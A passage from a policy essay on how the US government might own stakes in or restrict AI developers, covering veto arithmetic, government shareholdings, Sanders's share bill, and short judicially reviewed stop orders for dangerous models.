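Congress could also take back powers it has given to agencies, but Justice Neil Gorsuch expected that a president would veto the attempt. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need support from up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

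Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Such an agency could presumably keep the log and report abuses, but not refuse a release. Congress could require officials who want to refuse a release to ask a federal judge for an order, as they do for a search warrant. The president nominates federal judges but cannot dismiss them. Officials would still choose which developers to take to court, so a judge could stop an unfair refusal but could not make officials act against a president's friends.

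An American state could also hold a share in a company, as Lower Saxony does. Its governor would not answer to the president, but might be tempted to use the share to help win re-election.

### Holding shares without directing companies

Felix Wu compares ways for the US government to own parts of AI companies by whether they redistribute AI's economic gains and whether they strengthen public oversight. Altman's fund would mainly share the gains, and a golden share would provide only control. Sanders's bill would do both, so the people who vote the shares would control the companies and the source of payments to voters.

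A government that wants only revenue could take shares without votes. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, traces Sanders's bill to two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed taking shares instead of a traditional corporate tax, mainly to raise revenue for the costs of mass layoffs and other harms. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, contrasts the bill with Norway's fund, which grew out of oil revenues, and Canada's, which invests pension contributions.

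A government whose shares carry no votes still has a financial interest in the developer. Schneier on Security argues that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, and that American public pension funds put returns ahead of any other public purpose. Spreading the government's investment across the whole stock market would reduce its interest in any one developer.

### What changes for an AI developer

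A gas minister can usually wait three weeks, but officials may have only hours if testers discover that a new AI model can break into hospital computer systems. The interim orders in the British Act are a rough precedent. They let the minister freeze a deal during an assessment, and they end when she makes her decision. For an AI model, the law could let one official order a stop that lapses after 72 hours unless a judge or a second body confirms it. The law would also need to forbid a second stop based on the same evidence, or the official could renew the stop indefinitely.

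A short stop is also less useful for extracting favours. In the earlier example of a model that earns $500 million a month, a three-day stop would cost the developer about $50 million. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted almost three weeks, and nobody could tell in advance when they would end. A stop of that length would cost the developer in the example over $300 million.

Consent by default is tolerable for a model that the developer can switch off later. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a missed deadline could do permanent harm, so prior approval makes more sense, and courts should be able to order officials to decide if they delay.

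Some of the evidence about a dangerous model has to stay secret, because describing the flaw may teach others to exploit it. But the developer already has the model, so the government can usually show the developer the test results. The government might withhold an informant's identity or intelligence about foreign hackers, and a judge could examine the withheld evidence in a closed hearing. If a warning comes from a competitor, the judge should know this and could order the same test on the competitor's model. If both models failed and officials restricted only one, they would have to explain why.

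The judge would need experts for that, and many of the people who understand these models work for the developers. Conflict-of-interest rules could easily exclude almost everyone. Suppose the country has 30 qualified testers, of whom 24 once worked for one of three leading developers, eight for each. Excluding former employees of all three would leave six testers. Excluding only former employees of the company under review would leave 22, but 16 of them would have worked for its rivals and might still own shares in those companies. Requiring those 16 to sell their shares and publish their methods seems a better compromise than relying on the other six alone. Six people would have more models to test than they could manage, and a developer could hire them away one by one.
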